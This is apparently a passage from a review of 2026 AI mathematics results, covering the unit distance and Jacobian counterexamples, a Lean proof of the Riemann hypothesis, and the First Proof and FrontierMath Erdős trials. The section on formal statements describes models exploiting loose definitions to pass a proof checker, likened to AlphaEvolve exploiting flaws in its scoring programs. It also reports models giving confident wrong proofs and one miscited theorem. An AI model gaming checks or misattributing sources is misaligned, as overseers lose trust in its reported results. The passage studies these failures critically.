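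Alon and colleagues identify letting the degree of the number field grow as a new ingredient. High-dimensional number systems are a natural choice for codes and sphere packings, which are high-dimensional problems, but this problem is about points in a plane. Sawin explains why experts had little reason to try it. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take larger and larger regions of it. The main calculation then gives Erdős's bound whichever field one chooses, so there is no sign that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

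The nine disagree about how much originality this took. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less surprised once he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, since most people believed the conjecture.

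To make the question more precise, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ideas already in the literature add little difficulty, since experts either know them or need only a generic hint to look them up. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard construction, and to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and quite a bit shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem. The length of the list would measure what the model had to add to its sources.

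The proof is therefore a recombination, with at least one step that leading experts had missed or abandoned. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals.

### Separating a model from its sources

Wood points out that the model's paper doesn't cite closely related earlier work. When a human author leaves out such work, mathematicians assume that the author didn't know it and had the ideas independently. They can't assume this of a model that has probably trained on all of it. Experimenters can investigate a model's sources in several ways, but each leaves some doubt.

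**Open and unpublished problems.** Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark from 68 open Erdős problems because a model can't copy a solution that doesn't exist. They acknowledge that this rules out only recitation, since solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques. The October episode showed that an "open" problem may have a forgotten solution. Problems that mathematicians have solved but not published avoid some of this uncertainty, but part of a solution may still be online. The Fields Medallist Martin Hairer contributed one such problem to the First Proof tests after overlooking a partial proof on his own archived website.

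**Tracing the argument.** Experts can look for earlier appearances of each step, as Alon and colleagues did. A formal proof makes part of this easier because it must state which results it assumes. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof that assumes only two earlier results, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich. But a proof can borrow an idea without assuming the result it came from. Ellenberg and Venkatesh's use of the pigeonhole principle is not on that list, because the new proof carries out its own version of the argument in full. Finding a similar argument in an earlier paper also doesn't prove that the model used it, and a search that finds nothing may have missed a source. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, recommends that authors report how they searched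 for earlier work, which at least tells readers how thorough the search was.

**Switching web search off** prevents the model from looking up a solution during an attempt, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. Adamczewski and Bloom cut off their agents' network access and gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In an earlier benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, the same library made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the models already remembered whatever was useful in it or because they searched it badly. A model that does equally well without web search may therefore still depend heavily on the literature.

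**Training only on older text.** An experimenter could train a model only on text written before a certain date, then give it problems that people solved later. The model could then neither recall the solutions nor look them up. This is expensive because each date requires a new model. An early date also leaves much less text to train on, so a failure may only show that the model is weak. Later knowledge can still leak in through a modern introduction to an old book, an updated web page, or further training on recent problems.

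An easier version uses the training cutoff date that every model already has. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems first solved in the year before its cutoff, and 20% of those first solved in the year after. If the two sets are equally hard, memory of the published solutions may explain some or all of the 40-point difference. But the difficulty of research problems is hard to compare. Ideas also circulate in talks and lecture notes before the paper appears, so the model may already have seen parts of some later solutions.

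### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed testing a machine without access to the literature. The machine is given only the Ramanujan conjecture, as Ramanujan stated it, and must determine whether the conjecture is true with "no access to any outside data or theory" (Sarnak, *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, August 2026, quoted in Gamburd (2026), *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). Sarnak named the test after AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself.

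The statement needs only school algebra. Multiply out the infinite product

x (1 − x)^24 (1 − x²)^24 (1 − x³)^24 …

Let τ(n) be the coefficient of xⁿ in the series that begins x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, the size of τ(p) is at most 2p^(11/2). This limit is about 90.5 for p = 2, where the coefficient is −24, and about 842 for p = 3, where the coefficient is 252. Checking more primes by machine, however many, would not prove the conjecture for all of them. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974 using a large body of algebraic geometry that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed in the meantime.

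Sarnak predicts that the machine would fail, as it would on most theorems whose known proofs depend on abstract theories. He thinks mathematicians rely on such theories to understand and communicate ideas. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians could learn that important statements are true without understanding why. Jiang and colleagues note that Sarnak's article doesn't report any attempt to run the test.

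A machine that passed the test could not have borrowed its proof. But we would learn little from a failure, because no human has passed anything like it. Ramanujan couldn't prove his own conjecture, and Deligne started from decades of other people's work. The test also can't be given to an ordinary language model, which learns language from the texts that the test excludes. Even a prover built from scratch would need a formal language and some basic definitions, and whoever chose them would be supplying a little theory. A milder version could allow the mathematics known in 1916. It would be a form of date-limited training, and it would test whether the machine could invent the missing theory instead of all of mathematics.

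### Mathematicians also build on what they read

One objection to all these methods is that they hold models to a standard no mathematician meets. Erdős's grid relies on facts about sums of two squares that were centuries old when he used them. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, as having built a career on using techniques from one area of mathematics in another. The first section's definition of understanding an idea includes the ability to reuse and adapt it. A model shows this ability when it finds the right theorem in a distant field and makes it work on a new problem, wherever it read the theorem.

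The objection is right about recombination, but reciting still shows no more understanding in a model than in a student. The objection also leaves open how the model chose what to combine, which matters because a model can try far more techniques than a mathematician would. Shankar reports that, in its reasoning trace, the unit distance model goes quickly through a vast array of ideas before it reaches the crucial one, then develops that one methodically.

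To test how much the sources explain, an experimenter could take models whose training ended before May 2026 and ask them the unit distance question many times, including the papers by Ellenberg and Venkatesh and by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna in half of the prompts. If the papers made the models succeed often, finding the right sources was most of the difficulty. If the models still rarely thought of increasing the degree, the original model's success came more from how it combined its sources, or from luck.

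## What an answer, a construction and a checked proof each show

When a company announces that its model has solved a problem, the solution may be a single number, an arrangement of spheres or millions of lines of verified code. The table lists six kinds of output, roughly ordered by how much of a general claim each can settle.

| Output | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A final number | The answer to one question, if someone can confirm it | The reasoning may be wrong or missing. |
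| A pattern checked on some cases | The claim in those cases | The next case may break it. |
| A construction | That one can do at least this well | Something better may exist. |
| An explicit counterexample | That a general claim is false | It may only exploit loose wording. |
| An informal proof | The claim in every case, if every step holds | Readers may miss a gap. |
| A computer-checked proof | The formal statement in every case | The formal statement may differ from the intended claim. |

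A pattern that holds in the first few cases can fail later. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but at most 31 for six. A model's answer that the number doubles each time, based on the first five cases, would be wrong from the sixth onwards.

A construction proves a bound in only one direction. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions proves that at least 593 fit. Ruling out 594 would take an argument that covers every possible arrangement.

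The table's order is rough. A short counterexample often deserves more confidence than a hundred-page informal proof, because anyone can recalculate it. The table ranks outputs by what they establish about mathematics, which can be very different from what they show about the model.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

Suppose a model is asked for the largest product of two non-negative numbers that add up to 10. It replies that swapping the numbers doesn't change their product, so the product must be largest when they are equal, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. The answer is right but the argument is invalid. The same argument would show that the sum of the squares is largest at 5² + 5² = 50, but 50 is its smallest possible value. The largest is 100, from 10 and 0. A valid argument for the product writes the numbers as 5 + t and 5 − t, whose product is 25 − t², which is largest when t = 0. An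 examiner who marks only the final number would give both arguments full marks.

In spring 2025, for *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after their release, and had experts grade the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model tested scored below 5%, although similar models were doing well in contests that mark only final answers. The graders found that models made unjustified assumptions and generalized patterns from a few small cases to all cases.

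Those scores are now out of date. By July 2025, Huang and Yang's pipeline had scored about 85.7% on full proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the same Gemini model, and most of the proofs in question today are research proofs. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers, according to Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is a low rate of known errors, but only a minimum, because it depends on how many of the papers specialists have read closely.

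Reviewers also make mistakes. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. None of the assessments identifies a confirmed error in a main result. One reviewer had reported an error in the chapter on quantum information, where a condition seemed to use the probability of success instead of failure. The objection was valid for the text the reviewer had read, but the typeset manuscript was correct. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, and the bar meant "failure".

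The audit's most serious reservation is about the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One specialist found its analytic steps too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision, but did not identify a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviews, so their audit is not an outside assessment. Mathematicians who have used the proofs provide better evidence. Two later papers adapted the mechanism of the non-sofic group construction to produce new examples, which is hard to do without understanding the mechanism.

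### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point with n coordinates to another, computing each new coordinate with a polynomial. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, which subtracts x². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes a tiny region around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends different points near it to different places, so the map has an inverse near that point.

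A map can have an inverse near every point without having one overall. For example, if you look at a spiral ramp from directly above, neighbouring points appear in different places, but points on different turns can coincide. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that this can't happen with polynomial maps of complex numbers, so if such a map has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, it must have a polynomial inverse.

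In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

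Two calculations are enough to check the counterexample. The first is the Jacobian determinant, in which every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. The second shows that the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for instance, the last coordinate of the result is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. No inverse could send one point back to three, so the conjecture is false. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in an entry dated 20 July. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, but the two-variable case remains open, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out.

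The calculations don't explain why such a map exists. Terence Tao took up that question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The first coordinate has degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 coefficients had to be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each coordinate. By this count, such a map seems very unlikely to exist, and Tao thought brute force very unlikely to find it.

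Tao's explanation starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three different pairs have the same product. But if the two polynomials in a pair share no root, a small change to them moves each root only slightly, and we can still tell from the product which root came from which polynomial. If we also fix the scale, to rule out doubling one polynomial and halving the other, nearby pairs always have different products. Multiplication therefore has an inverse near every such pair, but not overall.

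A pair has five coefficients, so two conditions are needed to reduce the dimensions to three. One fixes the scale and rules out shared roots, and the other fixes a coefficient of the cubic. By luck, polynomial formulas in three free coordinates describe all the remaining pairs. In those coordinates, multiplication is Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes. The three points that the map sends to the same point correspond to the cubic z²w − w³/4, which factors as w(z − w/2)(z + w/2). Each point uses a different factor as the linear polynomial. Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why such coordinates exist, so this explanation is incomplete.

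Knowing how the map works made it possible to build more maps. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, started from another explanation, Speyer's, which uses tangent lines. Consider a map that takes a point on a parabola and a distance, and gives the point that far along the tangent there. It reaches some points in the plane twice, because each point outside the parabola lies on two tangents. In Alpöge's example, a typical point lies on three tangents of a different curve. Gao generalised this picture to higher dimensions and found new maps in four and five variables. Some of them are provably not just lower-dimensional maps with unchanged coordinates added. Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs, but Gao credits the main idea to himself.

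This is good evidence that people now understand the counterexample, since they can adapt the idea behind it, but it shows much less about what Claude understood. Claude may have been thinking about products of polynomials or tangent lines, or it may have reached the formula without thinking of either, and the formula is equally easy to check in both cases.

### Proofs too large to follow

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to thousands of cases, which a computer checked. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Williamson quotes William Thurston's view that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. A formal proof has since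 removed the remaining doubts about correctness, but the desire Thurston described is still unsatisfied.

A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek is a more extreme case. It concerns whether every whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. This is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. Anyone with a computer can check a colouring that works up to 7,824. A SAT solver showed that none works up to 7,825 by eliminating every possibility, and another program checked the resulting 200-terabyte proof.

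The people who designed this search understood how to divide up the cases, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825. Few people would say that the solver understood Pythagorean triples. A checked proof of a hard theorem can therefore exist without anyone or anything understanding why the theorem is true. To show that a language model understood its own checked proof, we need further evidence about how it found the proof or what it can do with the ideas.

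### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some obvious ones, have real part 1/2. Computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but infinitely many were left. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. It had no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

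The hypothesis is now proved. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proved that exact statement, as two independent tools confirmed.
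4. The proof was valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers came with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The fourth check matters because Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof pass. Those who ran the checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

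According to the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler, probably very soon. A shorter proof would give people less to digest, but they couldn't tell from its length which lines contain the ideas.

In the same announcement, Alpöge describes how he and Claude shared the work. He says he set them on a plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

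Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Decades ago Stepanov found an argument for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which you can find by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The plan was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have length √X to deal with the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

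If the account is accurate, Claude supplied at least one key idea and Alpöge supplied the direction. That would probably put the result at level C on Feng and colleagues' scale, where both sides contribute something essential. Alpöge is an expert who watched the work, but he works for Anthropic. He reports tens of such moments. To judge how well Claude could recognise a good idea, we would also need to know how many suggestions failed and who rejected them.

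An earlier attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do with less guidance. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. The staff member left every mathematical choice to the model, which generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It proved that over 66% of the zeros lie on the required line, up from the previous record of about 42%. This was a major result, but well short of the hypothesis. Comparing this attempt with the later proof can't isolate Alpöge's contribution, because the model may have improved by November and OpenAI had published a related result in October, which is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline of the proof.

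### When the formal statement misses the claim

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. They define a close pair as two primes p and q whose difference is at most 2, and ask for a proof that there are infinitely many close pairs. The definition doesn't require p and q to be different, so a model can take q equal to p and finish in a few lines using Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Every step is valid, but the result doesn't establish the twin prime conjecture, which is still open.

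Training a model to get proofs past a checker rewards it for finding such shortcuts, just as AlphaEvolve found flaws in its scoring programs. The danger is greatest when the model also writes the definitions. Alpöge's proof avoided this danger because other people had written and examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before.

Formal code can also prove less than readers assume, even without any trick. Buzzard writes, in a passage of his post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), that 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily have assumed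 that the code proved the main theorem.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares each item in a paper with its counterpart in the code. It distinguishes finished results from those that are missing, only planned, partly matched, or stated without a complete proof. LeanTrail doesn't count code as progress merely because it compiles.

The achievement reported in a headline can also differ from the theorem proved in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The official prize problem includes versions with a force, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without one. The formal proof, the paper and the phrase "solved Navier–Stokes" could each be right or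 wrong independently, and Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking them separately.

### Whether a proof has to give insight

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. They observe that for most of history, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also gave readers their own reasons to believe the theorem, because in principle anyone could go through it without trusting anybody else. A reader who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on a report of that check.

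The opposing view is that a checked proof counts as a proof no matter who can follow it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales cares about the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilisation. By that standard, a formal proof is better than a proof in a journal article, which usually leaves out steps.

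Reliance on reports is a weak reason to deny that the Lean code is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians trust one another's results outside their own specialities. Most readers of a difficult journal article can't check its proof, but anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean check, using a choice of independent programs. De Toffoli and Duede's definition would also mean that the same argument wasn't a proof in November but could become one later, once somebody had explained it. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold even though nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true.

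Their complaint is much stronger as an account of what is missing. Pagel expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own research in which the proof was easy compared with sensing that some such theorem ought to exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether they were the right ones to introduce.

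Whether a result is true, whether people understand it, and whether the model understood it are separate questions. A checker can settle only the first, while digestions such as Tao's and Gao's address the second. On the third, a checker's result can mislead. A model may pass by using a shortcut or an enormous case search. It may also find the right idea and explain it well but drop a minus sign, and Lean will reject the proof. Human proofs often contain small mistakes like this, and mathematicians don't usually conclude that the author understood nothing.

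An experimenter could use the Jacobian counterexample to test the third question directly. They could take a model whose training ended before July 2026, show it Alpöge's formula without any explanation and ask for a four-variable counterexample that doesn't just add an unchanged coordinate. Checking the new map's determinant and finding two points that it sends to the same point would again be a routine calculation. Showing that the map is really new would take more work, as it did for Gao. A model that succeeded reliably in a few attempts would show that it can adapt the idea behind the formula.

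## Controlled trials on unpublished and unsolved problems

Most of the results described so far became known because a company or a mathematician chose to announce them. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four gaps in such announcements that Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture:

1. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
2. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what the attempts cost.
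3. They seldom publish the prompts and conversations, so mathematicians may have steered the model.
4. Much of the solution may already have been in print.

Fifth, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody gives different models the same problems under the same conditions, so we can't tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve them.

OpenAI's October 2026 release fills some of these gaps. The company posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that it claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it claimed full solutions to about 6% of the problems it posed. It published prompts and condensed summaries of the model's work for only ten results. It gave an average cost, but some results may have cost far more. OpenAI says that its theorem about the zeros of the zeta function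 did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the theorem needed much more computation. The release contains no results from other companies' models.

In a controlled trial, the organisers fix the problems, the budget and the grading rules in advance, and report every outcome.

### From an open contest to a refereed test

In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. Williamson thinks the project probably gives mathematicians the most comprehensive picture of what AI can do, although it hasn't run long enough to show a trend.

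Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch, which had ten problems, in *First Proof* in February. Anyone could work on them for a week before the solutions came out. According to The Sociable, the organisers found that two publicly available models gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

This batch involved several kinds of outside help besides the partial proof on Martin Hairer's website. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers sometimes couldn't tell how much work the AI had done by itself, and found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

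For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system received ten problems and had 24 hours to answer them without further interaction. Two or three experts then refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Before the test, the contributors recorded what was new in their own proofs and how hard those proofs had been to find. Nature describes the trial as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

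ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave passing solutions to five of the ten problems, at a total cost of $117. A UCLA team's harness around the same model passed the same five for $4,799. ProofCouncil, a harness that mostly called the same model, came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and passed six for $3,186. It failed another because of a technical fault, and the organisers thought it plausible that it would otherwise have solved that problem. A Princeton harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro also had faults and passed one. Together, the four systems passed seven.

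The passes differed widely in originality. Problem 2 concerned paper Möbius bands, which you make by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that the strip's length must be more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, he posed a variant in which triangular pieces of the strip can stretch and shrink, so that quoting his theorem wouldn't be enough. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

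Three systems received passing grades on this problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof into the new setting. Two of them kept his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper. The organisers note that the same copying by a human author would have counted as plagiarism. The copied labels are still useful evidence, because they identify the source of the idea. If the systems had used new notation, readers who didn't know Schwartz's paper might have credited them with years' worth of insight.

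Problem 5 concerns an equation for heat with random noise and a sharp push wherever the temperature is zero. The question is whether the temperature can have more than one long-run pattern of random variation. The contributors took four to five weeks to prove that it can't, and they needed people with different expertise. ProofCouncil proved this with a different argument, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

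A partial answer could also pass. Problem 3 is equivalent to a question about voting. Several people each vote yes independently with probability p, and their votes have weights that add up to 1. For which p do the yes votes have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? This inequality fails for p = 0.4, because three people with equal weights then need at least two yes votes, which happens with probability 0.352. The contributors could prove the inequality for all p up to 10^−46, and considered their main contribution to be a link to an older conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that link, but it determined whether the inequality holds for each p above 1/3, and proved that it holds for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees judged this correct and partly new, although neither the contributors nor the model had a complete answer.

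Some failures were hard to spot. The referees often found that the models wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove, and the rest of the proof followed trivially. It attributed the theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it.

### Seven solutions for $36, nine for $1,888

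The third batch tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October. First Proof (2026) reports that each system again had 24 hours and no human input, and that thirty reviewers graded anonymised answers. The organisers introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models that each system used.

| System | Models | Correct out of 10 |
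|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version, two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), answers were scored from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or above counted as correct. An answer that a system declined to submit scored zero. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to submit five answers and got three of the other five right.

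GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems and ProofCouncil cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. ProofCouncil may have solved two more problems because it made more attempts, reviewed and corrected its drafts more thoroughly, or benefited from models other than GPT-6 Astra. The scores can't separate these explanations. The difference could also be luck. If both systems solved 80% of such problems on average and all the problems were equally hard, ProofCouncil would still finish at least two ahead about 20% of the time.

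A later experiment suggests that the extra models may not have been necessary. *Continual Graph Memory* also describes a harness called Ansatz, whose workers and reviewers all ran on GPT-6 Astra without web access. Ansatz solved eight of the same ten problems within a time limit, and a ninth after its developers lifted the limit. This score is less reliable than ProofCouncil's nine, because a language model graded the answers and compared only their conclusions with the published ones, without reviewing the proofs.

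To separate the contributions, an experimenter could run ProofCouncil with GPT-6 Astra in every role, and again with the review steps switched off. They could also spend $1,888 on repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra alone and have it choose one answer per problem. MerLean's score of 4 shows that a harness can do worse than one of the models inside it.

Extra spending did not make up for a weaker model. Humanize, built on a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers generally found it less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

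The organisers also scored attribution and exposition. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers were correct, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition, so readers may still have to work hard to learn from these proofs.

ProofCouncil solved three more problems than in June, and OpenAI's model solved two more, both at a lower cost. The models had improved, but the problems were also different, so the scores don't measure the improvement precisely.

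### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

First Proof's problems have known solutions, most of them short. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of problems that nobody had solved when they assembled it in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems on his website because he thought they were especially interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

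Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

A score of two to zero is weak evidence on its own that GPT-6 Astra is better. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would often solve both. But Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. The table includes these attempts as well as the earlier ones.

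| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two in its official score, every time it finished an attempt, so its lead on them was probably not luck. Adamczewski and Bloom also report 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems, all unsuccessful. An average over all 68 would hide this split. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

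Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

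Gowers's hypothesis distinguishes counterexamples from proofs, but Problem 74 required both. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give joined vertices different colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though each finite part of it can be made bipartite by deleting very few edges. They suspected that such graphs exist however strict the limit on deletions is. GPT-6 Astra's counterexample is a particular limit, and the model had to prove that every graph within that limit needs at most three colours. Recording the result of a trial only as "disproved" would leave out this general theorem.

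A model may fail a problem on the benchmark because it couldn't write the proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a Lean version that derived everything from first principles took 1.2 million lines. So a model might find the right argument for one of the 68 problems but run out of money while formalising it.

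On its benchmark page, Epoch AI lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. These solutions don't count towards the benchmark scores, because most came from outside the trial. But the 3% clearly measures what one model did with one attempt and a small budget, not what AI could do by the autumn. As solutions enter new models' training data, Epoch AI can keep the comparison fair by dropping the problems solved before a new model's training cutoff.

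### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

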